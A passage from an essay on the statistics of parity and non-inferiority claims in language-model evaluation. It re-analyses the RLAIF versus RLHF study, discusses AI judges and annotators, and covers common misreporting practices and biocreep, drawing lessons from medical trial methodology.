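To compare two models, developers need human labels on both models' answers. Fiedler found that estimating the judge's error rates once and reusing them for both models made the results worse. With shared error rates, the estimate for biology went from 12.7 to 33 points in the wrong direction. In mathematics it went from 4.6 to 8.9, although the judge's J did not differ significantly between the models. PPI++ with separate labels for each model gave an estimate of −0.9 points in mathematics, with an interval from −8.4 to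 +5.9 that contained the true value. In biology its estimate was in the right direction but about 10 points too large. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and making a weaker claim when J is low or clearly differs between the models.

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) derives a version that works on paired differences. People grade both models' answers to a random subset of questions, and the method uses the judge's ratings only to reduce noise in the average human-graded difference. A biased judge therefore makes the estimate less precise but does not shift it. The paper's experiments tested the method on single models, not on differences between models.

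All of these methods correct the AI judge to match the human labels, including any errors in them. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have settled their disagreements by a fixed procedure. If each label is one hurried vote with an error rate of 25%, the corrected difference is still only half the true difference.

### Whether an AI annotator can replace a human one

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) used TOST to test whether an AI annotator is interchangeable with human ones. The researchers replaced one person at a time with GPT-4o mini in a group of people who had labeled the same items, and checked whether Krippendorff's alpha stayed the same within a margin. They based the margin on the difference in alpha between two groups of people. The two datasets were film ratings from MovieLens and judgments of whether statements checked by PolitiFact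 were true. As a control, the researchers also replaced people with random labels.

| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by the AI | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Equivalence p-value for the AI | 0.004 | 0.155 |

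They concluded that the AI was interchangeable with a person for film ratings but not for fact-checking. The fact-checking comparison, however, lacked assay sensitivity. On PolitiFact, the random labels used as a control lowered alpha by only 0.008, less than a quarter of the margin, so a precise enough study would have found them equivalent to a person. Passing that comparison would therefore have been weak evidence that the AI was interchangeable with a person. On MovieLens, random labels lowered alpha by 0.035, which is outside the margin, so the AI's success there is stronger evidence.

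Group size is part of the reason. He and colleagues show that the effect of replacing one annotator shrinks in proportion to the number of annotators, so one person in 43 has very little influence. Alpha also doesn't capture differences in how annotators use the scale. On PolitiFact, the AI avoided "true" and "false" and chose ratings near the middle, yet alpha hardly changed.

The p-values are also flawed because the paper's formula for the standard error uses the number of bootstrap rounds, 300, as the sample size. This is the same mistake as dividing a bootstrap standard error by the square root of the number of resamples. On MovieLens, the p-values did tend to fall as the number of rounds rose.

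Omar and colleagues avoid some of these problems. Their test draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the AI's label, and checks whether alpha falls by less than a margin. The verdict comes directly from the spread of the bootstrap results. The test is also one-sided, so an AI that raises agreement can pass. On CIFAR-10H, an image dataset with known answers, 8 of the 9 AI setups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

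The margin is 10% of the human disagreement (1 − alpha), so it widens as people agree less. Replacing one of three labels with a random one removes about two-thirds of alpha. When alpha is below about 0.13, that loss is smaller than the margin, so random labels can pass. In simulations, they started to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Both datasets that He and colleagues used are below that threshold, though MovieLens is only slightly below it.

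### Saturated benchmarks

Benchmarks with answer keys can lack assay sensitivity too. If nearly every model answers nearly every question correctly, the benchmark is saturated and leaves little room for scores to differ.

Suppose the starting model scores 96.8% on 2,000 questions, the reference method's model 97.0% and the test method's model 96.9%, with a flip rate of 1% for each pair. The 95% interval for the test method's difference from the reference runs from about −0.5 to +0.3 points, so it passes with a 1-point margin. But the starting model also passes, with an interval from about −0.6 to +0.2. Because few answers flip on a saturated benchmark, the intervals are narrow and look like strong evidence of parity, even when the benchmark can't distinguish the trained models from the starting model. Benchmarks that are far too hard also fail to distinguish models, since models that all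 guess will get similar scores.

Errors in the answer key also make it harder to detect a difference between the methods. If 3% of the listed answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 97%, and a model that scores higher may have learned the same mistakes.

The European Medicines Agency allows equivalence trials to use patients in whom a difference would be easier to detect, if the result can be expected to hold for other patients. It also prefers measurements on a scale to yes-or-no outcomes. An AI developer can likewise use harder questions, or give partial credit for each step of a solution. But keeping only the questions that the reference method's model answered correctly and the starting model did not would be unfair to the test method, which would have to match some answers that were correct by luck. The developer can instead use other models to choose the questions, then check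 on the new set that the reference method clearly beats the starting model.

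## A published claim re-analysed: AI feedback against human feedback

RLHF needs people to compare thousands of pairs of answers, which is slow and expensive. In *RLAIF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a language model makes the comparisons. (This is a different team from the Lee and colleagues who studied AI judges.) They estimated that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67, and concluded that RLAIF performs on par with RLHF. The first version of the paper covered only summarization, and the version published in 2024 added helpful and harmless dialogue.

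### How the study worked

For summarization, the researchers started with about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts that people had already compared. PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, then labeled the same pairs. The researchers trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels. They used the two reward models to train separate copies of the same small version of PaLM 2, which had been fine-tuned on summaries that the Reddit users had written themselves. Using the same pairs for both methods was a good choice because only the source of the labels differed.

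For summarization and helpful dialogue, raters ranked answers from several models without ties. For harmless dialogue, they judged each answer separately as harmful or harmless. The study collected about 2,000 rating instances in all, each with three raters. Agreement among raters, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.6 to 0.7, compared with about 0.33 expected from guessing.

| Share of comparisons won | Summarization | Helpful dialogue |
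|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF against the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 52% |

In the harmlessness task, 64% of the starting model's answers were harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 88% for RLAIF.

### How large a loss the results rule out

Lee and colleagues set no margin. In the first version of their paper, they reported that the difference between 71% and 73% was not significant (p = 0.25), but a non-significant difference cannot support parity. That p-value fits an unpaired test that treats all 1,200 summarization ratings as independent. Its standard error is about 1.8 points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5.6 to +1.6 points. At the lower end, AI feedback would lose about a quarter of RLHF's 23-point advantage over an even split.

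The direct comparison between RLAIF and RLHF is better evidence, but the paper does not give the number of prompts used. The table shows what we could conclude from a 50% win rate with different numbers of prompts and one judgment per prompt.

| Prompts | 95% interval | Margin must exceed | Margin with 80% power if the methods are equal | Interval for effect retained, summarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
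| 200 | 43.1% to 56.9% | 6.9 points | 9.9 points | 65% to 125% |
| 500 | 45.6% to 54.4% | 4.4 points | 6.3 points | 74% to 111% |
| 1,000 | 46.9% to 53.1% | 3.1 points | 4.4 points | 79% to 105% |

The summarization comparison probably falls between the first two rows. If three people rated each post, 1,200 ratings cover 400 posts. Each dialogue test set held about a third of 2,000 prompts, so each dialogue comparison could have used at most about 670 prompts.

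Having three raters per post narrows the interval a little. The average correlation between two of the three raters' rankings is (3W − 1) / 2, which is 0.4 to 0.55 here. If raters' choices between RLAIF and RLHF are equally correlated, three ratings of one post give about as much information as 1.4 to 1.7 ratings of different posts. With 400 posts, the interval extends about 4 points to either side of 50%, so on summarization the RLAIF model would pass with a 5-point margin and fail with a 3-point one. On helpful dialogue, where it won 52% of comparisons, about 200 prompts would be enough to pass with the 5-point margin.

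A 5-point margin is stricter for summarization than for helpful dialogue. With 400 prompts, the cautious estimate of RLHF's advantage over the starting model (M1) is about 19 points for summarization and 9 for helpful dialogue. Losing 5 points would leave about three-quarters of the advantage on summarization but less than half on helpful dialogue.

### The effect retained and the length of summaries

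On summarization, RLAIF's win rate against the starting model was 21 points above an even split and RLHF's was 23 points above, so RLAIF retained 21/23, or 91%, of RLHF's effect. Because the paper rounds win rates to whole percentages, the unrounded ratio could be anywhere from 87% to 96%. The last column of the table adds sampling error, assuming a correlation of 0.4 between the two methods' results against the starting model on the same post. Even 1,000 posts would not quite be enough to show that RLAIF retains at least 80% of the effect.

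The trained models also wrote longer summaries, averaging 164 characters for RLAIF and 161 for RLHF, compared with 132 for the starting model. After adjusting for length, Lee and colleagues estimated win rates of 59% for RLAIF and 61% for RLHF. The effect retained is then 9/11, or 82%, though rounding of the win rates alone could put it anywhere from 74% to 90%.

The adjustment also lowered RLAIF's win rate against RLHF from 50% to 47%. If the interval still extends 4 points each way, RLAIF no longer passes with a 5-point margin. The researchers call the adjustment imperfect because it uses a simple regression to describe how length affects preference. It may also remove a real benefit if the longer summaries won because they included more of the important information. A parity claim is safer if it holds with and without the adjustment.

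The effect retained also depends on the scale used to measure improvement, which here is win-rate points. A common alternative is the log-odds, ln(w / (1 − w)) for a win rate w, which is the scale of the Bradley-Terry model. In log-odds, the effect retained is 90% before the length adjustment and 81% after it, so the choice of scale hardly matters here. It would matter if both methods nearly always beat the starting model. For win rates of 95% and 99%, the effect retained is 92% in points but only 64% in log-odds.

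### Luck in training

The paper does not say how many times the researchers trained each model. If they trained each one only once, the results describe two particular models. Some of the paper's other experiments suggest that another pair could have produced different results.

In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two RLAIF models that differed only in the prompt for the AI labeler. One prompt produced labels that matched human choices 76.1% of the time, and the other 78.0%. Raters preferred the model trained on the more accurate labels in 59% of comparisons. This could mean that small improvements in labels make a large difference to the model, as the researchers suggest, but chance variation between training runs could produce the same result.

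The better of those two models seems to have used the same set-up as the main RLAIF model, but its results differ. The RLHF set-up also appears in an experiment that combined human and AI feedback. The table compares the results, with length-adjusted figures in brackets.

| Summarization | Main experiment | Other experiments |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against the starting model | 71% (59%) | 67% (63%) |
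| RLHF against the starting model | 73% (61%) | 74% (67%) |
| Effect retained | 91% (82%) | 71% (76%) |

The second column combines two separate experiments, so its effect retained is only approximate. It is also unclear from the paper whether the researchers trained new models or only collected new ratings. Either way, an effect retained of 91% is much less certain than it looks.

Suppose a model's win rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run of each method, the 95% interval for the difference between the methods would extend at least 5.5 points each way, no matter how many prompts the raters judged. The study therefore could not support a 5-point margin for the methods themselves.

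### Whether the raters could have noticed a loss

Including the starting model was one of the study's strengths. Both methods clearly beat it, so the raters could recognize the effect of training. The 59% result also shows that they could tell two similar models apart. The researchers dropped a fourth dataset because neither method improved on the starting model there. That was reasonable, since parity would have meant little, but it limits the claim to tasks where RLHF works.

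The raters' disagreement is a weakness. If it all came from independent mistakes, a W of 0.6 to 0.7 would mean that the votes understate true differences by roughly a quarter to a half, so a 5-point margin on the votes would allow a true loss of about 7 to 10 points. The problem could be worse for the comparison of RLAIF with RLHF, because W also covers easier comparisons, such as those with the starting model.

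Forced rankings add to this, because raters who saw no difference between two summaries still had to put one first. Lee and colleagues note that the two methods often produced similar summaries, so some of the choices were probably random.

An even win rate can also hide differences that cancel out. In the researchers' examples, RLHF summaries more often invented facts, such as the age of a post's author, while RLAIF summaries were more often ungrammatical or incoherent. The researchers did not measure how common either fault was. Someone summarizing medical notes would care far more about the invented facts.

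The researchers chose which saved version of each model to evaluate by using an AI judge and then inspecting the answers themselves. If the judge had similar preferences to the AI labeler, it may have picked a good version of the RLAIF model and a weaker version of the RLHF model.

### Harmlessness is a claim of superiority

RLAIF halved the rate of harmful answers compared with RLHF, from 24% to 12%. This is a claim that RLAIF is better, so an ordinary significance test is enough, without a margin. With 200 prompts, an unpaired 95% interval for the difference runs from about 5 to 19 points, and about 80 prompts would have been enough for significance. The difference would also still be significant if results varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, so the evidence is stronger than for either parity claim.

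The harmlessness result doesn't show that RLAIF is better overall. A model can become more harmless by refusing more requests, and these ratings would not record the lost helpfulness. To claim that RLAIF is safer and equally helpful, the researchers would have to show both for the same model.

### How later authors repeat the claim

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) conclude in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that RLAIF's improvement is "on par with or greater than" RLHF's. In the slides for their conference talk, they say that RLAIF performs "on par" on all three tasks, which understates the harmlessness result and makes the evidence for the other two tasks look equally strong.

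Several later works state the claim more firmly. Tie (2025) writes in *Large Language Models Post-training* that RLAIF can be "comparable to or even superior to RLHF", without saying that the superiority concerns harmlessness. A comparison in *O-Researcher* (2026) lists alignment quality as comparable at a lower cost. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) makes the strongest claim, describing the study as "validating AI feedback as a substitute". Even a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), repeats that RLAIF can match RLHF on summarization and dialogue without giving a margin or an interval.

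Other publications word the claim more carefully. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) refers to "reported parity", and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that RLAIF "can be competitive in some settings". The second description is closest to what the data support.

### Newer comparisons of AI and human feedback

Much of the newer evidence concerns labels rather than the models trained on them. Lee and colleagues reported that their AI labels matched human choices 78% of the time, slightly above the 73% to 77% agreement among people. But they measured the 78% on pairs where people had been fairly confident, which makes the comparison too favorable to the AI. Later results vary with the task:

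- *TaP* (2025) found that people agreed with each other on nearly 80% of pairs, and with AI labelers about as often or more, up to 90%.
- *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared labels with a trusted reference set. On uncontroversial pairs, people working alone matched it 81% of the time and AI alone 75%. On subjective pairs, the figures were 76% and 63%. People working with AI tools did best, with 93% and 84%.
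- In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a model predicted individual buyers' choices between descriptions with 61.6% accuracy, which the researchers judged too low to replace people.

Label agreement is not enough to show whether AI feedback trains a model as well as human feedback does. With enough labels, a reward model can average out random mistakes, but it learns consistent ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that human data has high noise and low bias. If AI labels have low noise and high bias, the two kinds of labels could produce quite different models even when their agreement rates are equal. The book also says that researchers have not fully established where AI feedback does better than human data.

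In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma (2024) questions the choice of starting model. In many pipelines, this model is trained on answers from a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5, and then on feedback from a stronger one, such as GPT-4. Sharma found that this mismatch explained virtually all of the gain from reinforcement learning, and that fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone worked better. A better starting model could also have changed the effect retained in Lee and colleagues' study. However, their RLAIF model won 68% of comparisons with the starting model even when the AI labeler was no larger than the model being trained, so a larger labeler cannot fully explain their gains.

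The most direct recent test compares the two kinds of data at equal cost. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) priced a human-labeled pair at $1.30 and an AI-generated one at 1 to 2 cents. They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, with two seeds per configuration. An AI judge compared the models' answers with reference answers on 2,048 prompts.

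On helpfulness, synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every shared budget up to $1,000. Human data beat the best synthetic result only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. On summarization, human data never caught up. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best win rate was 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data.

These results favor AI feedback, but they don't isolate the effect of the labels. In the synthetic datasets, an AI wrote the prompts and answers as well as choosing the winners, so the gap may come from better answers rather than better labels. The final judge was also an AI. Banerjee and colleagues checked it against two human annotators, but on summarization the two annotators agreed with each other on only 60% of 50 comparisons. At $1.30 each, the 92,000 human comparisons in Lee and colleagues' study would cost about $120,000, roughly nine times the $13,000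 budget.

Banerjee and colleagues also found that training on one popular source of human preferences, based on Reddit votes, made models worse. Matching RLHF is therefore easy if its human data is poor enough. Anyone claiming parity has to say which human data the reference method used and show that training on it improved the model.

### A design that would settle the claim

A new study could keep the best feature of the original design, with people and a current AI model labeling the same pairs and both methods starting from the same model. It would also need the following:

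1. **A margin set in advance.** After the length adjustment, RLHF's advantage on summarization was 11 points. A 5-point margin could give away almost half of that, while a 3-point margin would keep about 73%.
2. **Several runs of each method.** The researchers would pair each RLAIF run with an RLHF run, and count each pair's win rate as one observation. They would evaluate both after a fixed amount of training, so that no AI judge chooses the versions.
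3. **Ratings that can reveal a loss.** The same raters would compare both methods with the starting model and judge some planted pairs with small known faults. They could declare a tie but would then say which way they leaned, and the main test would use that choice. The researchers would also report results at equal length.
4. **A separate test for harm.** The models that pass on helpfulness would also have to produce no more harmful answers than a preset limit allows.

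Suppose again that luck in training has a standard deviation of 2 points per run. For 80% power at the 2.5% level, a 3-point margin would need about 12 runs of each method and 1,000 comparisons per pair of runs. A 5-point margin would need about 7 runs of each method and 500 comparisons per pair. At $1.30 per judgment, the 12,000 comparisons for the 3-point test would cost about $16,000, roughly an eighth of the cost of 92,000 human labels.

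## Common ways in which parity claims are misreported

Authors can misreport parity even when every score is correct. They may use a stronger word than the data support, or set up a comparison that the cheaper method was very unlikely to lose. Readers can spot many of these cases from the paper alone.

### Non-significance reported as equality

Some papers treat the lack of a significant difference as evidence of parity. They usually report a p-value above 0.05 next to a phrase like "on par" or "lossless", with no margin and no confidence interval. Even Kübler and colleagues, whose paper is about detecting losses, conclude that the FP8 version of Llama 8B has "no accuracy concerns at all" because their tests found no significant loss. Their data happen to support a parity claim, since the 95% interval runs from −0.3 to +0.4 points. But a test with only a few hundred questions could have produced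 the same p-value of 0.60 with an interval many times as wide.

Knopov and Shvai compared BERT models after one million and two million steps of pretraining, in five matched pairs of runs. On the small RTE benchmark, the models trained for one million steps scored 4.0 points higher, with a 90% interval from −1.3 to +9.4. The difference is not significant, but it would be wrong to report that the two perform equally well, because the data give almost no support to that claim. By their formula, showing equivalence within 1 point would take about 705 runs at each training length.

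A common mistake is to report a failure to find a difference as equivalence. Authors can fix this by printing the interval for the difference and stating the largest performance loss it doesn't rule out. Before collecting any results, *Certifying Compressed Language Models* registered a plan that commits the researchers not to make this mistake.

### A margin that is missing, late or too wide

A paper that sets no margin can call a method "comparable" however much worse it performs. Choosing the margin after seeing the results is little better, because researchers can place it just beyond the end of the confidence interval. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages setting or changing a margin afterwards, since a company can hardly prove that the data did not influence it. A margin is suspect if it has an unusual value such as 3.5 points, comes without a reason, or differs between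 two versions of a paper.

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) shows how much the choice of margin can affect a parity claim. The paper compares designs for the router, the part of a model that decides which of its specialized components handle each piece of text. It compares them by their loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Five of ten pairs of designs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03 or 0.05. The paper reports all three results, so readers can choose which margin to use. If it had reported only one, it could have claimed that either half or all of the pairs were equivalent.

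The paper also tested a different kind of router as a control, to check that its measurements could reveal a real difference. The control's loss was 0.033 lower than that of the best design in the main comparison, with a 90% interval from −0.041 to −0.025. The measurements could therefore detect a real difference, but the wider margins were too loose. The control's interval lies inside ±0.05, so it would count as equivalent at that margin, and at 0.03 the result is inconclusive. Only the 0.02 margin clearly separates the control from the rest, and half of the pairs fail at that margin.

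*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when language models should hand a task to a tool, has a similar problem. It found two conditions equivalent within 5 points, using three runs of each. The paper acknowledges that 5 points is also its threshold for an effect of the models' preferences, so the test could miss an effect almost that large. The three runs also capture only random variation on the servers, so they are little guide to how much the result would vary in a new study.

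Some authors compare the margin with the estimate instead of with the interval. Kübler and colleagues discuss earlier work in which Dutta and colleagues called accuracy losses of up to 2% negligible. Llama 8B with 4-bit weights lost 1.7 points and would pass that rule. But the interval extends to a loss of 2.2 points, so the data do not show that the loss is below 2 points.

Authors who did not fix a margin in advance can still report the interval, or the tightest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does, but they should avoid the word "equivalent". Authors who did fix a margin should keep it even if a slightly wider one would have supported the parity claim, as *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* did. That paper also showed that its 5-point margin was narrow enough to rule out a system, since the best one built on GPT-4.1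 would have needed a margin of 12 points.

### A failed superiority study recast as non-inferiority

A team may expect its cheap method to beat RLHF, find no significant improvement, and then report parity in the abstract. The European Medicines Agency says that such a change of objective is rarely acceptable once a clinical trial has started. The original plan will not include a suitable margin, and its comparison treatment may be wrong for the new purpose. Lapses in running the trial, which would have counted against a superiority claim, may now help the company claim parity.

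A parity claim may be a fallback, made after a method failed to show an improvement. One sign of this in an AI paper is an introduction that predicts better answers, followed by a conclusion that reports equal ones at lower cost. Another is an equivalence test run after a first test found no significant difference, as in the listening study of audio equalization. Only a dated plan could show whether the authors intended to test for equivalence from the start.

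The honest report says that the study aimed to show an improvement, did not find one, and could not rule out a loss of up to a stated number of points. A new study can then test for parity. Teams that would be happy with either result can plan to test non-inferiority first, and superiority only if the first test succeeds. The agency accepts several objectives in one trial if the company specified them in advance and controlled the error rate.

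### "Matches" for a result that is significantly worse

The version of Llama 8B with 8-bit attention is non-inferior to the original at a 2-point margin but also significantly worse, so it would be false to say that it "matches the original". An accurate description, "loses about 0.8 points, and probably no more than 1.2", is hardly longer.

In *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations*, Aberegg, Hersh and Samore (2017) examined 182 comparisons from medical non-inferiority trials that five leading journals published between 2011 and 2016. The new treatment was significantly worse in 22 of them. Under the standard scheme for reading such trials, only 4 of the 22 counted as inferior, while 15 counted as inconclusive and 3 as non-inferior. All 28 results in which the new treatment was significantly better counted as superior.

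Aberegg and colleagues see this as a bias toward new treatments. The scheme is defensible if the only question is whether the loss exceeds the margin, but a reader told only that a result is "inconclusive" will not guess that the evidence already shows a loss. In one trial, antibiotics for appendicitis failed 27 percentage points more often than surgery, with a margin of 24. It was correct to call the result inconclusive at that margin, but the reported one-sided interval did not reveal that antibiotics were significantly worse.

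Reporting only the lower end of the interval hides this, so authors should always give both ends so that readers can check for it in a few seconds.

### Parity on an average or on selected benchmarks

The version with 8-bit attention did slightly better than the original on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, but lost accuracy on the three largest of the six benchmarks. A developer who published only the MuSR result could say that the model had lost no accuracy. The small gain probably means little, because the unmodified model's MuSR score also rose by 0.5 points when Kübler and colleagues ran it on different hardware.

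Averaging over all six benchmarks prevents this selection, but it can hide a loss on one of them, as it did with the 8-bit-weights version's loss on GPQA. Readers who see "on most benchmarks" or "on average" should therefore check the full table. It also helps to compare the new paper's benchmarks with those in the reference method's own paper. If the new paper drops two benchmarks on which the reference method did especially well, the authors should explain why.

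Authors should list the benchmarks before testing and report the results on all of them with uncertainty intervals, including any benchmarks they later decide are unsuitable. The abstract can give the worst result alongside the average, for example "0.2 points lower on average and 1.9 points lower on GPQA".

### The best run against an ordinary one

Reporting the best of several runs overstates a method's performance. If the scores of a method's runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of three runs will average about 1.7 points above the method's true average, the best of five about 2.3 and the best of ten about 3.1. So if the test method is 2 points worse than the reference, its best run out of five will still, on average, beat a single run of the reference.

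Choosing among a model's saved versions, or checkpoints, by their scores on the test questions also inflates the reported result. A developer may score 20 checkpoints, report the highest score and describe that checkpoint as the final model. Warning signs include words such as "best" and "peak", a single score with no measure of spread, and a different number of seeds for each method.

Comparing the best run of each method is fairer, but it favors the method with less consistent results. With five runs each, the best run scores about 3.5 points above the method's average if the standard deviation is 3 points, but only about 1.2 points above it if the standard deviation is 1 point. The comparison makes sense if a developer plans to train five models and keep the best. The method's cost must then include all five runs, and the developer has to pick the best model on separate validation questions.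 For most claims, it is simpler to report the average and every individual run.

### An under-tuned or unsuitable reference

A cheaper method can also reach parity because the reference was poorly tuned. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises tuning the reference with at least as much care and compute as the new method, and notes that many apparent improvements shrink or disappear when researchers do this. For example, suppose RLHF scores 71% after careful tuning and 68% with default settings. A cheaper method that scores 68% matches the default version but trails the tuned one by 3 percentage points.

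In *Agentic Proposing* (2026), the model Qwen3-4B performed worse after training on MetaMath, an established set of math problems. The researchers attribute the drop to the problems being too easy, since the model already solved 89% of a sample from MetaMath before the training. The paper uses MetaMath training as a baseline for a claim of improvement. If someone had claimed parity with that baseline instead, the original model would have met the claim without any further training.

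*Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* describes the same condition in medicine. If a reference treatment lacks good evidence of its own, we usually learn little from showing that another treatment is equivalent to it.

Unequal testing conditions can also make a reference look weaker than it is. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) criticizes studies that gave a model many attempts per problem after training but only a few before training. A model that solves a problem in 40% of its attempts will solve it at least once in three attempts 78% of the time. When researchers matched the number of attempts and used multiple seeds, several well-known gaps shrank or disappeared. These were claims of improvement, but the same mismatch could make a weaker test method look equal to the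 reference.

Readers can look up what the reference method scored in other papers with the same model and benchmark. If it scores several points lower in the new paper, the authors need to explain why. They should also state how much tuning each method received. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests wording that gives the number of tuning runs (30 in its example) and says that the final results come from fixed settings and separate seeds. Checking whether the reference method clearly beats the starting model would have exposed the MetaMath problem.

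### Savings that leave out costs

Parity claims usually come with a claimed saving, which authors tend to check less carefully than the scores. Suppose one run of the reference method costs $10,000 and one run of the test method costs $1,000, so the authors report a 90% saving. If they needed 50 trial runs to find settings that worked, they spent another $50,000. Someone who can reuse those settings saves 90%, but someone who has to search again for a different model breaks even only on the sixth run, assuming the reference needs no new tuning.

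The reported cost percentage may also cover only part of the process. In the RLAIF study, AI labels cost about a tenth as much as human ones, but both methods still need reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning cost $50,000 for each method and each used 92,000 labels, the whole process would cost about half as much with AI labels as with human ones.

Readers should check which costs a percentage comparison covers, because it is easy to leave out data, failed runs, tuning and the use of a larger model to generate training examples. The same costs should be counted for both methods, since it would be just as misleading to include development costs for the test method but not for the reference.

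An expected benefit may also fail to appear. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* gives the example of dissolving heart stents, which their designers expected to require a shorter course of medication and cause fewer late blood clots. In later studies, such benefits could be absent, or patients did worse than with ordinary stents. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) treats the saving as a measured quantity, and its example sentence gives 95% intervals for both the difference in performance (−1.1% to +1.4%) and the saving in computing (36% to 44%).

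### How small losses accumulate

A series of papers can mislead readers even if each paper is accurate. Suppose the original reference method scores 71% and each later method scores 1.9 points lower than the one before it. With a 2-point margin, every later method is non-inferior to its predecessor, but the third later method scores 65.3%, which is 5.7 points below the original.

| Method | Compared with | True score | Loss in that comparison | Loss since the original |
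|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference | – | 71.0% | – | – |
| A | Original | 69.1% | 1.9 points | 1.9 points |
| B | A | 67.2% | 1.9 points | 3.8 points |
| C | B | 65.3% | 1.9 points | 5.7 points |

If three papers each compare a new method with the previous one and allow a 2-point margin, the third method, C, can score almost 6 points below the original. With a starting model that scores 59%, C would then keep only 53% of the original method's improvement, even though a reader of the three papers could conclude that C is on par with the original.

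Medical researchers call this biocreep. *A victim of its own progress* warns of it in migraine prevention, where several similar drugs compete. Coronary stents are another example, because manufacturers sometimes test a new generation only against the previous one. Requiring each new treatment to preserve a fraction of the effect does not prevent biocreep. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* notes that regulators typically aim to preserve at least half of the established drug's effect. After three such steps, only 12.5% of the original drug's effect could remain.

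Larger benchmarks do not help either. Suppose each new method truly scores 1 point below its reference. With 10,000 questions and a flip rate of 10%, a method passes a test with a 2-point margin about 89% of the time, and all three methods in a chain pass about 69% of the time. With 2,000 questions, each method has only a 29% chance of passing. But if ten teams each propose such a method, about three will pass, and any of these can become the next reference.

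A chain of comparisons is more likely to mislead when the individual comparisons are careless. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly finding non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Inattentive raters similarly raise the chance of wrongly finding parity in AI studies.

The losses are not inevitable, since some new methods will be better than the last. In the trials that Aberegg and colleagues reviewed, the new treatments were on average only 0.04 percentage points worse. This average may understate the loss, because small trials that found large losses seemed to be missing from the published record.

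#### Keeping the original reference

The remedy is to include the original reference method in every comparison and apply the margin to the total drop in performance from the original. Method B would then have failed, because it was 3.8 points behind the original. For a claim about finished models, the developer only has to keep the original model and run it on the new questions. For a claim about methods, the developer has to train the current starting model with the original method, which takes more work but avoids relying on old results.

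When retraining is impossible, a reader can add up the published differences between successive methods. Suppose three independent studies each found a loss of 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.6. The interval for each difference runs from −1.7 to +0.7, so each method passed with a margin of 2 points. The total loss is 1.5 points with a standard error of √3 × 0.6, or about 1.04, so the interval for the total difference runs from −3.5 to +0.5. The studies therefore don't show that the last method is within 2 points of the original. This calculation assumes each difference would be the same on the current benchmark and starting model. For drug trials, *A victim of its own progress* recommends a related safeguard, which is to base the margin at least partly on the original drug's trials against placebo.

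A developer who expects to make several cuts can test them together. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* addresses successive trials that each shorten a treatment further, using the last successful duration as the new standard. The proposed design avoids biocreep, the build-up of small losses from one trial to the next, by comparing all the durations in one trial. An AI developer could likewise train models with 100%, 75%, 50% and 25% of the human labels in one study and compare each reduced version with the one trained on the full set.

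### What reviews of drug trials found

Drug researchers have had guidelines for decades, but their reports still leave out important details. The table shows how often they stated a margin and gave any reason for it.

| Review | Trials | Margin stated | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aberegg and colleagues | 163 in five leading journals, 2011–2016 | 100% | 42% |
| Sengul and colleagues | 316 published in 2014 | 94% | 37% |
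| Sengul and colleagues | 507 published in 2019 | 95% | 57% |
| Totton and colleagues | 114 publicly funded UK trials, found in 2022 | 89% | 54% |
| Reinaud and colleagues | 208 publications of trials completed 2010–2015 | 94% | 41% |

Totton, Julious and colleagues (2024), in *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials*, found that 21% of the trials gave no reason for their margin despite having enough documentation to contain one. Another 25% had too little documentation to tell. Of the 62 trials that did give a reason, only 6 considered both what loss would matter in practice and what the data implied about beating a placebo. Most margins therefore lacked the M1 check. The clearest improvement in Sengul, Escobar and colleagues (2024), *Non-Inferiority Trials*, was in the use of patients' values, which helped to justify the margin in 0.3% of trials in 2014 and 21% in 2019.

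Stating a margin in the final paper does not show when the researchers chose it. Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked the public registry where researchers record clinical trials before they start. Of 266 trials completed between 2010 and 2015, only 8 (3.0%) gave the margin when they were registered. Another 20 first gave it after the main data collection had ended. Of 327 trials that first appeared in the registry between January 2022 and June 2023, 30 (9.2%) gave the margin at registration. The two samples are not closely comparable, because industry funded 60% of the earlier trials and 26% of the later ones.

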